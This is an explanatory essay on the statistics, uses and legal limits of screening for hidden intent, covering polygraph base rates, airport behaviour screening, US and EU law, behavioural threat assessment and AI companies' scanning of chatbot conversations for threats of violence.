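Suppose a system did well in a trial of this kind and a government installed it at every airport. The chance that a flagged traveller is an attacker would depend partly on the system's accuracy, but much more on how rare attackers are.

### How a flag changes the odds

Imagine that *N* people walk through a checkpoint and that a share *b* of them are attackers. If the system has sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, it flags *N* × *b* × *s* attackers and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* innocent people. Dividing the flagged attackers by the flagged innocent people gives the odds that a flagged person is an attacker:

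odds after a flag = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *s*/*f*

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, where *b*/(1 − *b*) is the odds before the flag and *s*/*f* is the likelihood ratio. The positive predictive value is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds. Odds of 1 to 4, for example, give 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. The rule holds for any test, whether for cancer, spies or deceptive AI models.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

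The National Research Council applied this arithmetic to an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, including ten spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected the polygraph to achieve in practice, and calculated the results at three thresholds.

| Share of spies the test is set to catch | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
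|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 8 | 1,598 | 5 | 0.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 | 340 | 15 | 1.4 percent |
| 20 percent | 2 | 39 | 51 | 4.9 percent |

If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999 before the test. At the threshold that catches eight spies, failing the test multiplies these odds by 5, to about 1 to 200. At a stricter threshold that catches only two spies, failing multiplies the odds by about 50, but 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal, and the test misses the other eight spies.

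The same test's flags are more reliable in a criminal investigation, where guilt is more common. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, a threshold set to catch 80 percent of them flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83 percent of its flags are correct.

For half of its flags to be correct in the workforce with ten spies, the test would have to flag spies at 999 times the rate it flags loyal employees (a likelihood ratio of 999), because loyal employees outnumber spies 999 to 1. At 80 percent sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 16 percent to about 0.08 percent, which would mean flagging about eight loyal employees instead of 1,598. If the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width, that requires an accuracy index of about 0.998.

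Finding a riskier group to test can help far more than improving the test. The National Research Council calculated how many loyal people a test flags for each spy it catches when the threshold is set to catch half the spies. If one person in 1,000 is a spy, raising the test's accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.90 reduces the number from 545 to 70. If one person in ten is a spy, the number is about five even with an index of 0.60, which is not much better than chance.

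Passing the test also means less than people tend to think. At the most lenient threshold, passing lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only from 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent. Yet the National Research Council found that officials in several agencies widely believed that a person who passes a polygraph test is "cleared".

Real programmes seem to have used lenient thresholds. The US Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people, about 3 percent, showed significant responses or provided substantive information. The council calculated that a test that flags 3 percent of people would catch 48 percent of major violators if its accuracy index were 0.90, but only 25 percent if it were 0.80.

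The FBI tested about 700 of its staff after discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy. Fewer than 1 percent had results that examiners could not resolve. With a 1 percent flag rate and an accuracy index of 0.80, a test would catch 13 percent of spies. If Hanssen had taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying, and the results had been independent, he would have had about a two in three chance of passing all of them.

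### One attacker among a million travellers

Attackers at airports are much rarer than spies in the council's example. Suppose one traveller in a million is an attacker, and a scanner catches 78 percent of attackers and clears 78 percent of innocent people. For every million travellers, it will flag about 220,000 innocent people and have a 78 percent chance of flagging the attacker. An attacker is about 3.5 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent traveller, so a flag raises the probability that a traveller is an attacker from one in a million to about one in 282,000.

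The 78 percent figures are illustrative. They match the median laboratory result for the polygraph, and nobody has measured either figure for real attackers at a checkpoint. The base rate is also an assumption, and probably too high. A rate of one in a million would mean 1,300 attackers among the 1.3 billion people who passed through SPOT airports in two years.

Searching 220,000 people at 13 minutes each, as in SPOT, would take about 48,000 hours, and there would be a 22 percent chance that the attacker was not among them.

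The SPOT programme avoided large numbers of false alarms by searching only about one passenger in 16,000. But with a threshold that strict, officers as accurate as the polygraph in the median laboratory study would have caught only about 1 percent of attackers, assuming the scores they gave followed bell curves.

### Adding a second test

Doctors screen healthy people for uncommon diseases, so a defender of threat screening can reasonably ask why security agencies should not screen for rare threats. Most positive results in cancer screening are also false, but a woman with a suspicious mammogram may have a biopsy, which, though more invasive, is more accurate.

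The National Research Council notes that medicine only occasionally screens people for very rare conditions. When it does, either the first test is far more accurate than the polygraph appears to be, or doctors have a more accurate test to follow it. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so investigators can spend months examining a loyal employee's finances and contacts without proving that she is not a spy.

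Airports are in a better position because an officer can open a suspicious bag. If the attacker is carrying a bomb, a thorough search serves much the same purpose as a biopsy, but it will not expose an accomplice who is only studying the checkpoint. Because every passenger already goes through ordinary screening, the extra search helps only if it can find things that screening misses.

Agencies could also follow one imperfect test with another and flag only people who fail both. According to the National Research Council, the combined sensitivity is then the product of the two tests' sensitivities, and the combined false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates, but only if the tests are independent. This means that loyal employees who fail the first test must be no more likely than other loyal employees to fail the second, and the same must be true among spies.

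Here are the results of giving two tests to the 10,000 employees, each with 80 percent sensitivity and a 16 percent false positive rate:

| | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5 percent |
| Two tests with independent errors | 6.4 on average | 256 | 2.4 percent |
| Two tests that the same people fail | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5 percent |

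If two tests each have a likelihood ratio of 5 and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 25. If the same people fail both tests, the second adds nothing and the ratio remains 5. Most real pairs of tests are probably somewhere in between. An employee who reacts strongly to a question about espionage because she dreads a false accusation will probably react the same way next week, or when a different sensor is used.

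Even mediocre tests could find one attacker among a million people if there were enough of them and their errors were independent. If eleven such tests, each as accurate as the illustrative scanner, all flagged the same person, that person would more likely than not be an attacker. Only about 6 percent of attackers would be flagged by all eleven, but if the scores followed bell curves, an agency could add them up and catch about 60 percent of attackers with half of its flags correct. However, it is hard to find eleven signs of hostile intent that do not share the same errors, and FAST's readings probably did share them.

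In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) made a stronger version of this argument to a US Senate committee. Taipale, who directed a research centre on technology and security policy, was defending data mining, the automated search of large databases for patterns. He proposed combining separate models of activities that may precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers, acquiring weapons and attending training camps. These models' errors are more likely to be independent than those of three sensors measuring the same frightened person. They would still overlap somewhat, since an aid worker may send money to a war zone, travel there and know people under suspicion.

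### When false alarms are cheap

A low positive predictive value matters less if checking a flag takes few resources. *Rare Events*, a 2009 report by JASON, the panel of scientists that also reviewed FAST, suggests that one false alarm a month might be reasonable for a system that predicts terrorist attacks, if the alarm only prompts analysts to use a better and more expensive tool.

Credit card companies already work this way. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that a false fraud alarm only requires them to phone the cardholder, who doesn't usually mind. They also have many real frauds to learn from, and can limit the loss by shutting down the card.

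False alarms can be expensive, as China's earthquake warnings show. JASON describes how China predicted a large earthquake at Haicheng but gave no warning of the 1976 earthquake that killed a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s, the country had more than 30 widely publicised warnings, none of them accurate. The evacuations and lost business cost so much that the government introduced penalties for inaccurate warnings.

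Taipale adds that a flag can be useful even when it is nearly always wrong, because security agencies have to decide whom to search anyway. He borrows the marketing term "lift" for how many times more common the target is in a selected group than in the whole population. The illustrative scanner has a lift of about 3.5. If officers can search 1,000 people in every million, they have a 0.1 percent chance of finding the attacker by picking people at random, and about a 0.35 percent chance by picking at random from those flagged.

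Officers could do better still by searching the 1,000 people with the highest scores. If scores follow bell curves, they would find the attacker about 6 percent of the time, or 60 times as often as by random selection. This is the best statistical case for using a weak test, but it depends heavily on the shape of the curves at their extremes. The highest scores among a million travellers may well belong to people with severe phobias, fevers or heart conditions, and a bell curve fitted to 100 healthy volunteers would not predict those scores.

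Lift also has to be real, unlike much of SPOT's reported advantage over random selection, which the design of the study may have produced.

### Testing a higher-risk group

Agencies could raise the base rate by testing only people who are already more likely to be a threat, which the National Research Council calls focused screening. Its examples are the hundreds of people US forces detained in Afghanistan in late 2001, many of whom might have belonged to al-Qaeda, and people with access to anthrax in US biological weapons facilities. If one in ten of the people tested is a true case, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 that catches 80 percent of true cases also flags about two innocent people for each one it catches.

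Testing a smaller group makes a flag more reliable only if spies are more common in that group. A commission headed by the former FBI director William Webster recommended giving polygraph tests only to staff "who may pose the greatest risk to national security", saying this would minimise the risk of false positives. The council replied that testing fewer people would reduce the total number of false positives, but not an honest employee's chance of failing. Staff with access to the most important secrets could do the most damage, but they are not necessarily the most likely to spy.

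Evidence other than the test has to identify the riskier group. Jonas and Harper argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that the lesson of the September 11 attacks is to find and combine information about specific suspects. This raises the base rate among the people tested, but the information may be enough to justify an investigation without the test.

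In *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, William Press of the University of Texas at Austin found that selecting people for screening by ethnicity is no more effective than random checks, even if ethnicity is correlated with risk. Scientific American reported the result in *Math against Profiling*.

For example, suppose that one of 1,000 regular travellers is an attacker, and that each of 100 people in a high-risk group is nine times as likely to be the attacker as each of the other 900. Officers select one person at a time and keep no record of whom they have already searched. If they select at random, they need 1,000 searches on average to find the attacker. If they search each high-risk person nine times as often as each other person, the average is still 1,000. They find an attacker in the high-risk group sooner, but take much longer to find one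 outside it because they keep searching the same innocent people.

Press proposes selecting people in proportion to the square root of their risk. In this example, officers would search members of the high-risk group three times as often as the others. This reduces the average to 800 searches, a gain of only 20 percent even with perfect knowledge of the groups' relative risks. Officers who could remember whom they had cleared would do better by starting with the riskiest people and working down the list.

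### Why nobody can measure sensitivity in the field

These calculations all use an assumed value for sensitivity, because measuring it requires a sample of attackers and airports see very few. An airport could easily measure its false positive rate. Almost all travellers are innocent, so the share that the system flags is almost exactly that rate.

In the proposed trial at a customs post, officers would need about 20,000 random searches to find 100 smugglers. If one traveller in a million is an attacker, they would need about 100 million thorough searches to find 100 attackers. Waiting for attackers to reveal themselves would yield too few cases to measure the system's sensitivity reliably. If three attackers passed through an airport over a decade and the system flagged all three, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37 percent. The count would also leave out anyone who passed unnoticed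 and then abandoned the plan.

JASON concluded that it is "simply not possible to validate" predictive models of rare events that have not occurred. It also examined a planned month-long exercise in which government analysts would search ordinary internet data for planted clues to invented terrorist plots. At least three plots were to take place or be under way during the month, and the analysts would know there was something to find. JASON pointed out that the exercise could not provide an estimate of the probability of detection or the false positive rate. It recommended running such games many times, with plots in only a few of them, and having a team play the terrorists and adapt to the defenders.

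Taipale thinks such teams, together with data on the more common crimes that precede attacks, can make up for the shortage of real cases. That is plausible for a model of weapons purchases, since a tester can buy the same chemicals as a terrorist and leave the same records. It is much less plausible for a sensor that measures bodily signals, because the tester does not intend to kill anyone.

Agencies could learn more from the cases they do have. The National Research Council found that federal agencies using the polygraph for screening did not collect data in a form that would let anyone assess its accuracy. Better records would help agencies measure its accuracy for common offences such as mishandling documents, but there would still be too few spies to measure how many the test catches.

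Even a good estimate of sensitivity could go out of date, because attackers can change their behaviour once they know what a system looks for. Taipale replies that trying to avoid detection can itself give people away. For example, when British forces set up roadblocks against the IRA, they often watched the side roads for drivers trying to avoid them. But a traveller who takes a beta blocker before his flight can slow his pulse without doing anything an officer would notice.

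## What a screening flag can justify: deterrence, follow-up and legal limits

A would-be attacker who hears about a new scanner may take a beta blocker to mask his reactions, or he may call off the attack. If the scanner deterred enough attackers, it could be worth its cost even if it detected nobody. Security agencies make a similar case for the polygraph, which they believe deters spies and prompts confessions. The National Research Council calls such benefits utility and treats them separately from validity. It gives the example of a burglar alarm sticker in a window, which may deter burglars even if the house has no alarm.

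### Deterrence

Polygraph screening could deter a spy from applying for a job that requires the test or from stealing secrets once hired, or it could lead him to resign when his test comes due. The council found no direct research on whether polygraph testing has these effects in any setting, but it heard many anecdotes.

John Anthony Walker, a retired US Navy officer, pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. His handlers reportedly told him not to start spying until he had reached the highest post that did not require a polygraph test, to refuse promotion beyond it, and to retire if promotion became compulsory. If the story is true, Soviet intelligence took the polygraph seriously, and the test may have kept Walker away from more valuable secrets. But he still spied, and the navy's predictable rules let his handlers work out which jobs he should avoid. Similarly, an attacker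 deterred by an airport scanner might choose a railway station instead.

Unpredictable tests should deter more people, just as drivers slow down when police move their speed traps around. The council notes that drug use in the US armed forces was lower after they introduced frequent random testing. But urine tests do detect drugs, and soldiers who doubt this will soon hear about colleagues who failed. Polygraph screening catches so few spies that other employees have much less reason to keep fearing it.

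### Admissions and the bogus pipeline

There is better evidence that people admit more when they think a machine can expose them. In a "bogus pipeline" experiment, researchers attach people to an impressive-looking device and tell them it can read their attitudes or detect their lies, although it does neither. In a 1978 study by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi, students received advance information about a test and were later asked whether they had received any. Of the 20 students attached to the device, 13 admitted they had, compared with one of the 20 who were not attached.

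Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research*, combined 31 studies and found that a fake lie detector, which participants believed was real, reliably made people less inclined to give socially acceptable answers. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show. This makes sense because someone who expects the machine to expose a false answer can avoid embarrassment by guessing truthfully.

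These experiments make it plausible that a polygraph prompts admissions, but a student who admits cheating risks far less than a spy who faces prison. The same pressure can produce false confessions. In a 1991 study by Meyer and Youngjohn, researchers showed people fake polygraph results indicating a strong reaction to a question about a minor theft they had not committed, and 17 percent later admitted the theft. Suppose investigators used this method on 99 innocent people and one guilty person. If the innocent people confessed at that rate and the guilty person had a 65 percent chance of confessing, as the students did, investigators would get about 17 false confessions and at most one true one. The two rates come from different experiments, so the example is only illustrative, but it shows why investigators need to check a confession against other evidence.

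The Pentagon reported in 2000 that its polygraph sessions, mostly through discussion with the examiner, had uncovered significant information that earlier interviews and investigations had missed. This suggests that the sessions were useful, but the Pentagon did not compare them with equally long and searching interviews that used a fake polygraph or none.

An admission is also weak evidence that the polygraph detects lies. Many people confess in the interview before the test, before any chart has been recorded. According to the council, an admission clearly supports the test's validity only if it comes after the test, when the examiner asks about a part of the chart that correctly indicated deception. Federal agencies did not record when admissions occurred, so nobody could tell how many met this condition.

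### What happens when people learn the test is weak

A benefit that depends on people believing in the test may not last. The council expected that proof of a technique's weakness "will surely undercut its utility" eventually. Once honest people learn how often the innocent fail the polygraph, some will leave or never apply. Guilty employees will learn that they have a good chance of passing, so the test will deter them less.

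The council's report has been public since 2003, and US agencies still use the polygraph. This shows that officials find it useful, but not that the people they test still believe it works. Many probably do, since few job applicants read reports on psychophysiology. But a foreign intelligence service can read them and brief its agents, so any deterrent effect that remains may be strongest on the least dangerous people.

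The council's proposed experiment with secretly substituted charts could also show how much the results depend on people's belief in the test, especially if researchers told half the participants its error rate beforehand. If real and substituted charts produced the same number of true admissions, the test's measurements would not be helping the agency obtain them. The agency might then get more deterrence from random bag searches or audits of computer access, which do not depend on a false belief.

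### False confidence and lost staff

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, before the FBI arrested him in 1994. Treating a pass as proof of loyalty would therefore be dangerous, although one case cannot establish how often spies pass.

How much a pass should reassure investigators depends on the test's threshold. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that an officer is a spy. On the council's figures for a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, a pass would reduce that chance to about 6 percent if the threshold catches 80 percent of spies, but only to about 17 percent if it catches 20 percent. Programmes that fail very few people are closer to the second case, so a pass in one of them should lower suspicion only slightly.

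Yet some agencies gave new employees who had passed the polygraph full access to classified material before their background checks were complete. The council also heard suggestions that staff may watch their colleagues less carefully where everyone has to take the test. A weak test can therefore make an agency less safe than no test if people relax other precautions because of it.

An agency can also lose good people because of testing, including some who pass. A scientist with rare skills may take a university job rather than risk her career on a test that honest people sometimes fail. Nobody seems to have counted such losses, and doing so would be hard because people who never apply leave no record.

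### Deference to a score

Leaving the decision to a person, a safeguard defenders of screening often cite, protects innocent people only if that person is willing to overrule the machine. An officer who ignores a flag and turns out to be wrong may face an inquiry, while one who searches an innocent traveller will probably never hear about it. The officer therefore has a reason to follow the score even when he doubts it.

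American judges have worried about the same thing in jurors. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), Justice Thomas wrote that the "aura of infallibility" around polygraph evidence can lead jurors to give up their duty to judge credibility. Only four of the nine justices supported that part of the opinion, and Thomas argued that the risk existed without measuring it. Border officers, unlike jurors, see many flags and may learn that most are false, which could lead them to ignore all flags, including the correct ones.

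### Matching the consequence to the evidence

A flag may be good enough to justify opening someone's bag but not nearly good enough to justify refusing them a job. The table lists what an innocent person could lose from each use of a flag and the evidence needed to justify that use.

| Use of a flag | Cost to an innocent person | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research, with scores hidden from officers | Some privacy | A plausible theory and a sound trial design |
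| Brief extra look | A few minutes and some embarrassment | A field trial in which flags beat random selection |
| Detailed inquiry | Weeks or months under suspicion | Known error rates, and a follow-up that can settle the question |
| Refusal of work or entry | A career, a journey or a place of safety | Independent facts about the person |
| Detention | Liberty | Independent evidence of a crime or an immediate threat |

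It makes sense to allow research on unproven methods, because nobody can validate a device without trying it. But sensors may record people who have not consented, and a trial can turn into a programme before anyone sees the results. TSA took SPOT nationwide without first checking whether it found dangerous people. Hiding scores from officers, as planned for Project Hostile Intent, protects travellers and makes the results more trustworthy.

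Even a weak signal could be worth using to select travellers for a brief extra look, because the look inconveniences each of them only slightly and opening a bag can settle the question. But if a scanner flagged 220,000 people in every million, spending two minutes with each would take officers about 7,300 hours. The checks would also fall repeatedly on the same people. A salesman with a fear of flying might set off the scanner every week, while most of his fellow passengers never did.

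Random selection avoids this unfairness and is harder to beat. A terrorist group could send members through a scanner on harmless trips, then give the bomb to one who was never flagged. This would not work against random selection, because being passed over on earlier trips doesn't make someone less likely to be picked on the next. Agencies should therefore have to show that flagged people are more likely to be carrying something dangerous than people picked at random. SPOT's validation study was meant to show this but could not, because officers treated the two groups differently.

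The council advised that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should not be a basis for personnel action. An investigation gives innocent employees a chance to be cleared. In the council's example of 10,000 employees, investigating all 1,606 who failed, at 100 hours each, would occupy about 90 investigators for a year. An intelligence agency might consider that effort worthwhile to find eight spies.

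An inquiry prompted by a screening flag may neither find the people with hostile intent nor clear everyone else. An inquiry is much better justified when it concerns a specific incident. If three people had access to a stolen document and one reacts strongly to details only the thief should know, it is reasonable to investigate that person first.

**Refusal of work or entry.** An agency can argue that nobody has a right to a job that involves secrets, and that if two applicants are equally good, it should hire the one who passed the test. In the council's example, about one in 200 people who fail is a spy, compared with about one in 4,200 who pass, so the applicant who passed is about 20 times less likely to be a spy.

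This is a serious argument, but it assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which nobody has shown applicant screening can reach. A foreign service may also train its applicants to pass. At the threshold the argument uses, the agency would turn away about one in six loyal applicants. If anxious people or members of stigmatised groups fail more often, it would keep turning away the same kinds of people, and none of them could rebut a chart as they could a specific allegation.

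An agency can reject an applicant after a polygraph session for reasons other than the chart. The FBI told the council that it might reject applicants who admitted a felony, revealed something they had left off the application form, or seemed to be trying to beat the test. Investigators can check an admitted felony, and it may be a good reason to refuse someone a job. Suspicious behaviour during the test is much weaker evidence, for the same reasons that suspicious behaviour in an airport queue is.

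The stakes vary more at a border. A tourist who is turned away may lose a holiday, but an asylum seeker may be in danger at home. She is also likely to be frightened of officials whether or not she is lying.

A flag can justify a search, but it gives officers no reason to hold anyone for longer than the search takes. Longer detention could be defended on hours and lives alone if one traveller in a million had a bomb that would kill 300 people. Holding 220,000 flagged people for an hour each would take up about 25 years of their time in total, for a 78 percent chance of holding the bomber. But that base rate is probably much too high, and officers would find the bomb by searching. If they find a detonator, they can arrest the traveller because of it. If they find nothing, the chance that he is an attacker is about one in 282,000 even at that rate, far too low for the probable cause that American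 police need to arrest someone.

### US law on polygraphs

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or asking employees and applicants to take a lie detector test. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide*, employers also may not punish people for refusing, and workers can sue over violations.

The Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024), the federal government may also give polygraph tests to many contractors for intelligence and counterintelligence purposes. Private security firms may test applicants for certain guarding jobs, and drug companies may test applicants who would have access to controlled substances.

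Other private employers may ask an employee to take a polygraph test only while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must reasonably suspect that he was involved and explain why in writing before the test. The Act also bars the employer from dismissing him because of the polygraph chart without additional supporting evidence.

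These conditions fit the research fairly well, since they limit testing to a known event and a small group of suspects. But the government exemption allows mass screening, for which the evidence is weakest. Its defenders can say that detection is more valuable there, because a spy in a weapons laboratory could do far more harm than a thief in a shop, but that does not make the test more accurate.

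Courts have mostly been more sceptical of polygraphs than security agencies have. Edward Scheffer, an airman working as a drug informant, took a polygraph test soon after giving a urine sample. The examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the sample contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken the drug and wanted to use the polygraph result to support his account. A military rule excluded all polygraph evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court found "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable" and held that the rule did not violate his right to present a defence.

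The ruling allows courts to exclude polygraph evidence but does not require them to. In 1998 most states excluded it automatically, while some federal appeals courts let trial judges decide. State courts still differ:

- Michigan bars evidence that someone took or refused a test as well as the result. The Michigan Courts' *Polygraph* guide cites a 2025 case that restated this rule.
- New Mexico took the opposite view in 2004, when the New Mexico Supreme Court held that results are reliable enough to admit if the examiner is qualified and follows the state's rules.
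- South Carolina's supreme court dealt with a different question in a case reported by the South Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Criminal Practice* (2026). Kenneth Eastwood confessed to murder shortly after police told him he had failed a polygraph test, and he later said that the confession was false. The court held that the jury should have heard what police told him, because it could help explain a false confession whether or not the test was accurate. It upheld his conviction because it thought the error had not affected the verdict.

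Scheffer also argued that the government must consider polygraphs reliable, since it uses them itself. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the government uses them mainly to screen staff, where the consequences are less severe than in a criminal trial. Screening usually does have milder consequences, and a conviction should require stronger proof than a decision to ask more questions. But the polygraph is probably more accurate when the questions concern particular conduct, as in Scheffer's case, than in staff screening.

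### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some uses of AI and attaches conditions to others. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count tiredness or pain as an emotion, so an employer may still use a camera that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep. Its preamble justifies caution on the grounds that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and may not generalise. These grounds are close to the criteria that Barrett and colleagues used to test whether a scowl reveals anger.

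The ban does not cover travellers. An airport that used a camera to look for anger among its baggage handlers would break the law unless the safety exception applied. If border police used the same camera on passengers, the system would be classed as "high-risk" and permitted under certain conditions. A company selling a test like EyeDetect to employers might also argue that the test measures mental effort, not emotion.

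A separate ban covers AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police could not use software to flag a man as a likely bomber based only on his age, nationality and temperament. They may use AI to help assess his involvement in a crime if they already have objective facts linking him to it, such as his fingerprints on a detonator. It is less clear whether the ban covers a scanner like FAST. Its makers could argue that a racing pulse is neither a profile nor a personality trait, but a critic could reply that the scanner predicts a crime without any fact linking the person to one.

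The EU AI Act lists "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when authorities use them in policing, migration, asylum or border control. It also lists systems that assess whether a person entering the EU poses a security risk. A successor to iBorderCtrl would therefore probably be high-risk but not banned, provided other EU or national law allowed it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that high-risk systems must meet requirements meant to ensure that they work accurately and that someone has assessed their risks. It also rejects two common defences, both of which iBorderCtrl's defenders had used. Adding a human decision-maker does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and regulators should assess components that together influence a decision about a person as one system. The AI Act itself requires that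 the people overseeing a high-risk system can override it and know they may be tempted to rely on it too much. The guidelines are not binding on courts, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the Act was amended because technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The delay gives developers time to run proper trials. It also lets police and border agencies use polygraph-like AI for 16 more months without meeting the Act's requirements on accuracy and oversight, although data protection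 and human rights law still apply.

The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could buy its own version of Polygraph+ to question its officers, and neither the workplace ban nor the high-risk rules would apply.

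## Evidence of intent in words and preparations

A person's words and preparations are much more direct evidence of a planned attack than his pulse is. A man who plans to shoot his former colleagues may have a steady pulse when he walks into their building, but he needs a gun, he has to know when they will be there, and he may have told his brother what he is going to do.

Investigators use evidence of intent in words and preparations in behavioural threat assessment, a method that the US Secret Service pioneered in the 1990s through research on attacks against public figures. The agency's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) says that these programmes aim to find people who may pose a risk and to intervene, and that they "are not designed to predict who will become violent".

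### How threat assessment works

A case typically starts with a report. For example, a warehouse worker might tell her manager that a colleague who just lost his job said everyone there would be sorry. The remark is ambiguous, so investigators talk to the man's family and colleagues, check police and court records, and look at what he has posted online.

Threat assessors try to determine whether a person is moving towards violence. Possible signs include buying a weapon, learning when former colleagues work, studying earlier attacks, and giving away possessions. The assessors then choose a response that might reduce the risk, such as mental health treatment, help with a dispute, a court order temporarily removing the person's guns, or an arrest.

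A colleague's report of a threat raises the base rate before the assessment begins, because people reported for threats are probably more dangerous than people in a checkpoint queue. Investigators can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the reported remark, and they often have more time than a checkpoint officer. For 59 percent of the attackers the Secret Service studied, the first warning sign appeared more than a year before the attack.

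Investigators do not look for a type of person. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Their ages ranged from 12 to 88, and the researchers found no useful demographic profile, except that 94 percent were male.

### What attackers did beforehand

Silver and colleagues did this study for the FBI, mostly from police files. The Secret Service used public sources to study 173 attacks carried out by 180 people between 2016 and 2020. Each attack hurt or killed at least three people, and about a quarter of the attacks did not involve a gun.

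| Behaviour before the attack | Silver and colleagues | U.S. Secret Service |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed violent intent to a third party ("leakage") | 56 percent | No separate figure |
| Made any threatening or worrying communication | No separate figure | 66 percent |
| Threatened the target | 35 percent, including confrontations | 23 percent |
| Watched or researched the target | 14 percent approached or watched it | 18 percent of attacks |
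| Researched earlier attacks | 21 percent | 4 percent of attacks |

The figures for planning are probably too low. The Secret Service found details of specific preparations for only 31 percent of the attacks, although it judged all of them deliberate. The FBI researchers could not tell whether 46 percent of their shooters had researched earlier attacks. Scouting was often unnecessary, since 73 percent of the shooters had a connection to the place they attacked, such as a job or a school. Shooters with no connection were more likely to watch or research the place.

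Buying a weapon is a limited clue to intent. In the FBI study, 40 percent of the shooters legally bought a gun for the attack, but 35 percent already had one. Threats often left out the place or time. Of the 41 attackers in the Secret Service study who had threatened their eventual target, 16 said where they would attack and 14 said when. The Secret Service therefore advises communities not to wait for a specific threat before acting.

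People around the attackers often noticed that something was wrong. Someone had reported worrying behaviour to the police in 41 percent of the FBI's cases, but Silver and colleagues found that nobody had reported leakage to the police. Yet in an earlier Secret Service study of planned school attacks that never happened, 82 percent of the plots were discovered because someone reported worrying communications.

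This evidence does not depend on a distinctive inner state (premise 1), because calm and frightened attackers both need weapons. It also comes from actual attackers rather than volunteers. The percentages give some idea of how many attackers could be caught by paying attention to what they say, but they are not quite sensitivities, because a screener might have missed or dismissed the same remarks.

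### The missing comparison with harmless people

Studies of past attackers work backwards from the attack, so they do not show how many harmless people make similar remarks or buy similar guns.

The 66 percent figure for worrying communications could therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many harmless people have ever said or written something comparable. If 1 percent have, such a remark multiplies the odds that a person is an attacker by 66; if 20 percent have, by about 3.

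The Secret Service does give a population figure for one characteristic. It found psychotic symptoms in 28 percent of the attackers, and cites an estimate that about 3.5 percent of the population experiences psychotic disorders. The measures differ slightly, but they suggest the symptoms were about eight times as common among attackers as in the general population. Even so, millions of Americans have had such a disorder, and almost none will carry out a mass attack.

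Silver and colleagues say that considerable research and experience show no correlation between directly threatening a target and later attacking it. Several studies they cite concern threats to politicians, judges and celebrities, so the result may not hold for threats against a colleague or a former partner. They call their own study "purely descriptive" and warn readers not to use its findings as a checklist.

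Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. About six weeks before a 21-year-old man killed 23 people at a superstore in 2019, he legally bought a rifle. According to lawyers for his family, his mother called the police because she worried about his age, maturity and inexperience with guns. An officer asked whether he had made threats or was suicidal. She said no, and the officer told her that he was allowed to own the rifle. The officer had no evidence of a plan, and other parents of young men who buy rifles must have had the same worry, even though the call now looks like a missed chance to prevent a massacre.

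The FBI researchers suggest comparing attackers with people who behaved in worrying ways but had no real intent to attack. That would help, though police intervention complicates the comparison. If a man makes threats, receives treatment and never hurts anyone, investigators may have prevented an attack or he may never have intended one. The Secret Service considers threat assessment the best available practice, but the number of attacks it prevents is hard to measure for the same reason.

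### Scanning conversations with chatbots

Threat assessment usually depends on a person noticing something and reporting it. AI companies can search for signs of violence in everything their users write. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, flag conversations or accounts.
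2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Investigators examine the most serious cases using structured criteria, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts.
4. OpenAI tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The user does not have to name a target, a weapon and a time for OpenAI to contact the police. This is sensible because few attackers in the Secret Service study supplied such details. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations. A question about when a shopping centre is busiest is harmless by itself, but more worrying from someone who has spent a week asking about rifles and describing his hatred of the people who work there.

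Chatbots may also give companies access to plans that nobody else would have seen before an attack. Forty of the attackers the Secret Service studied left journals, videos or other material that others found only afterwards. Someone who would once have written his plans in a notebook may now discuss them with ChatGPT.

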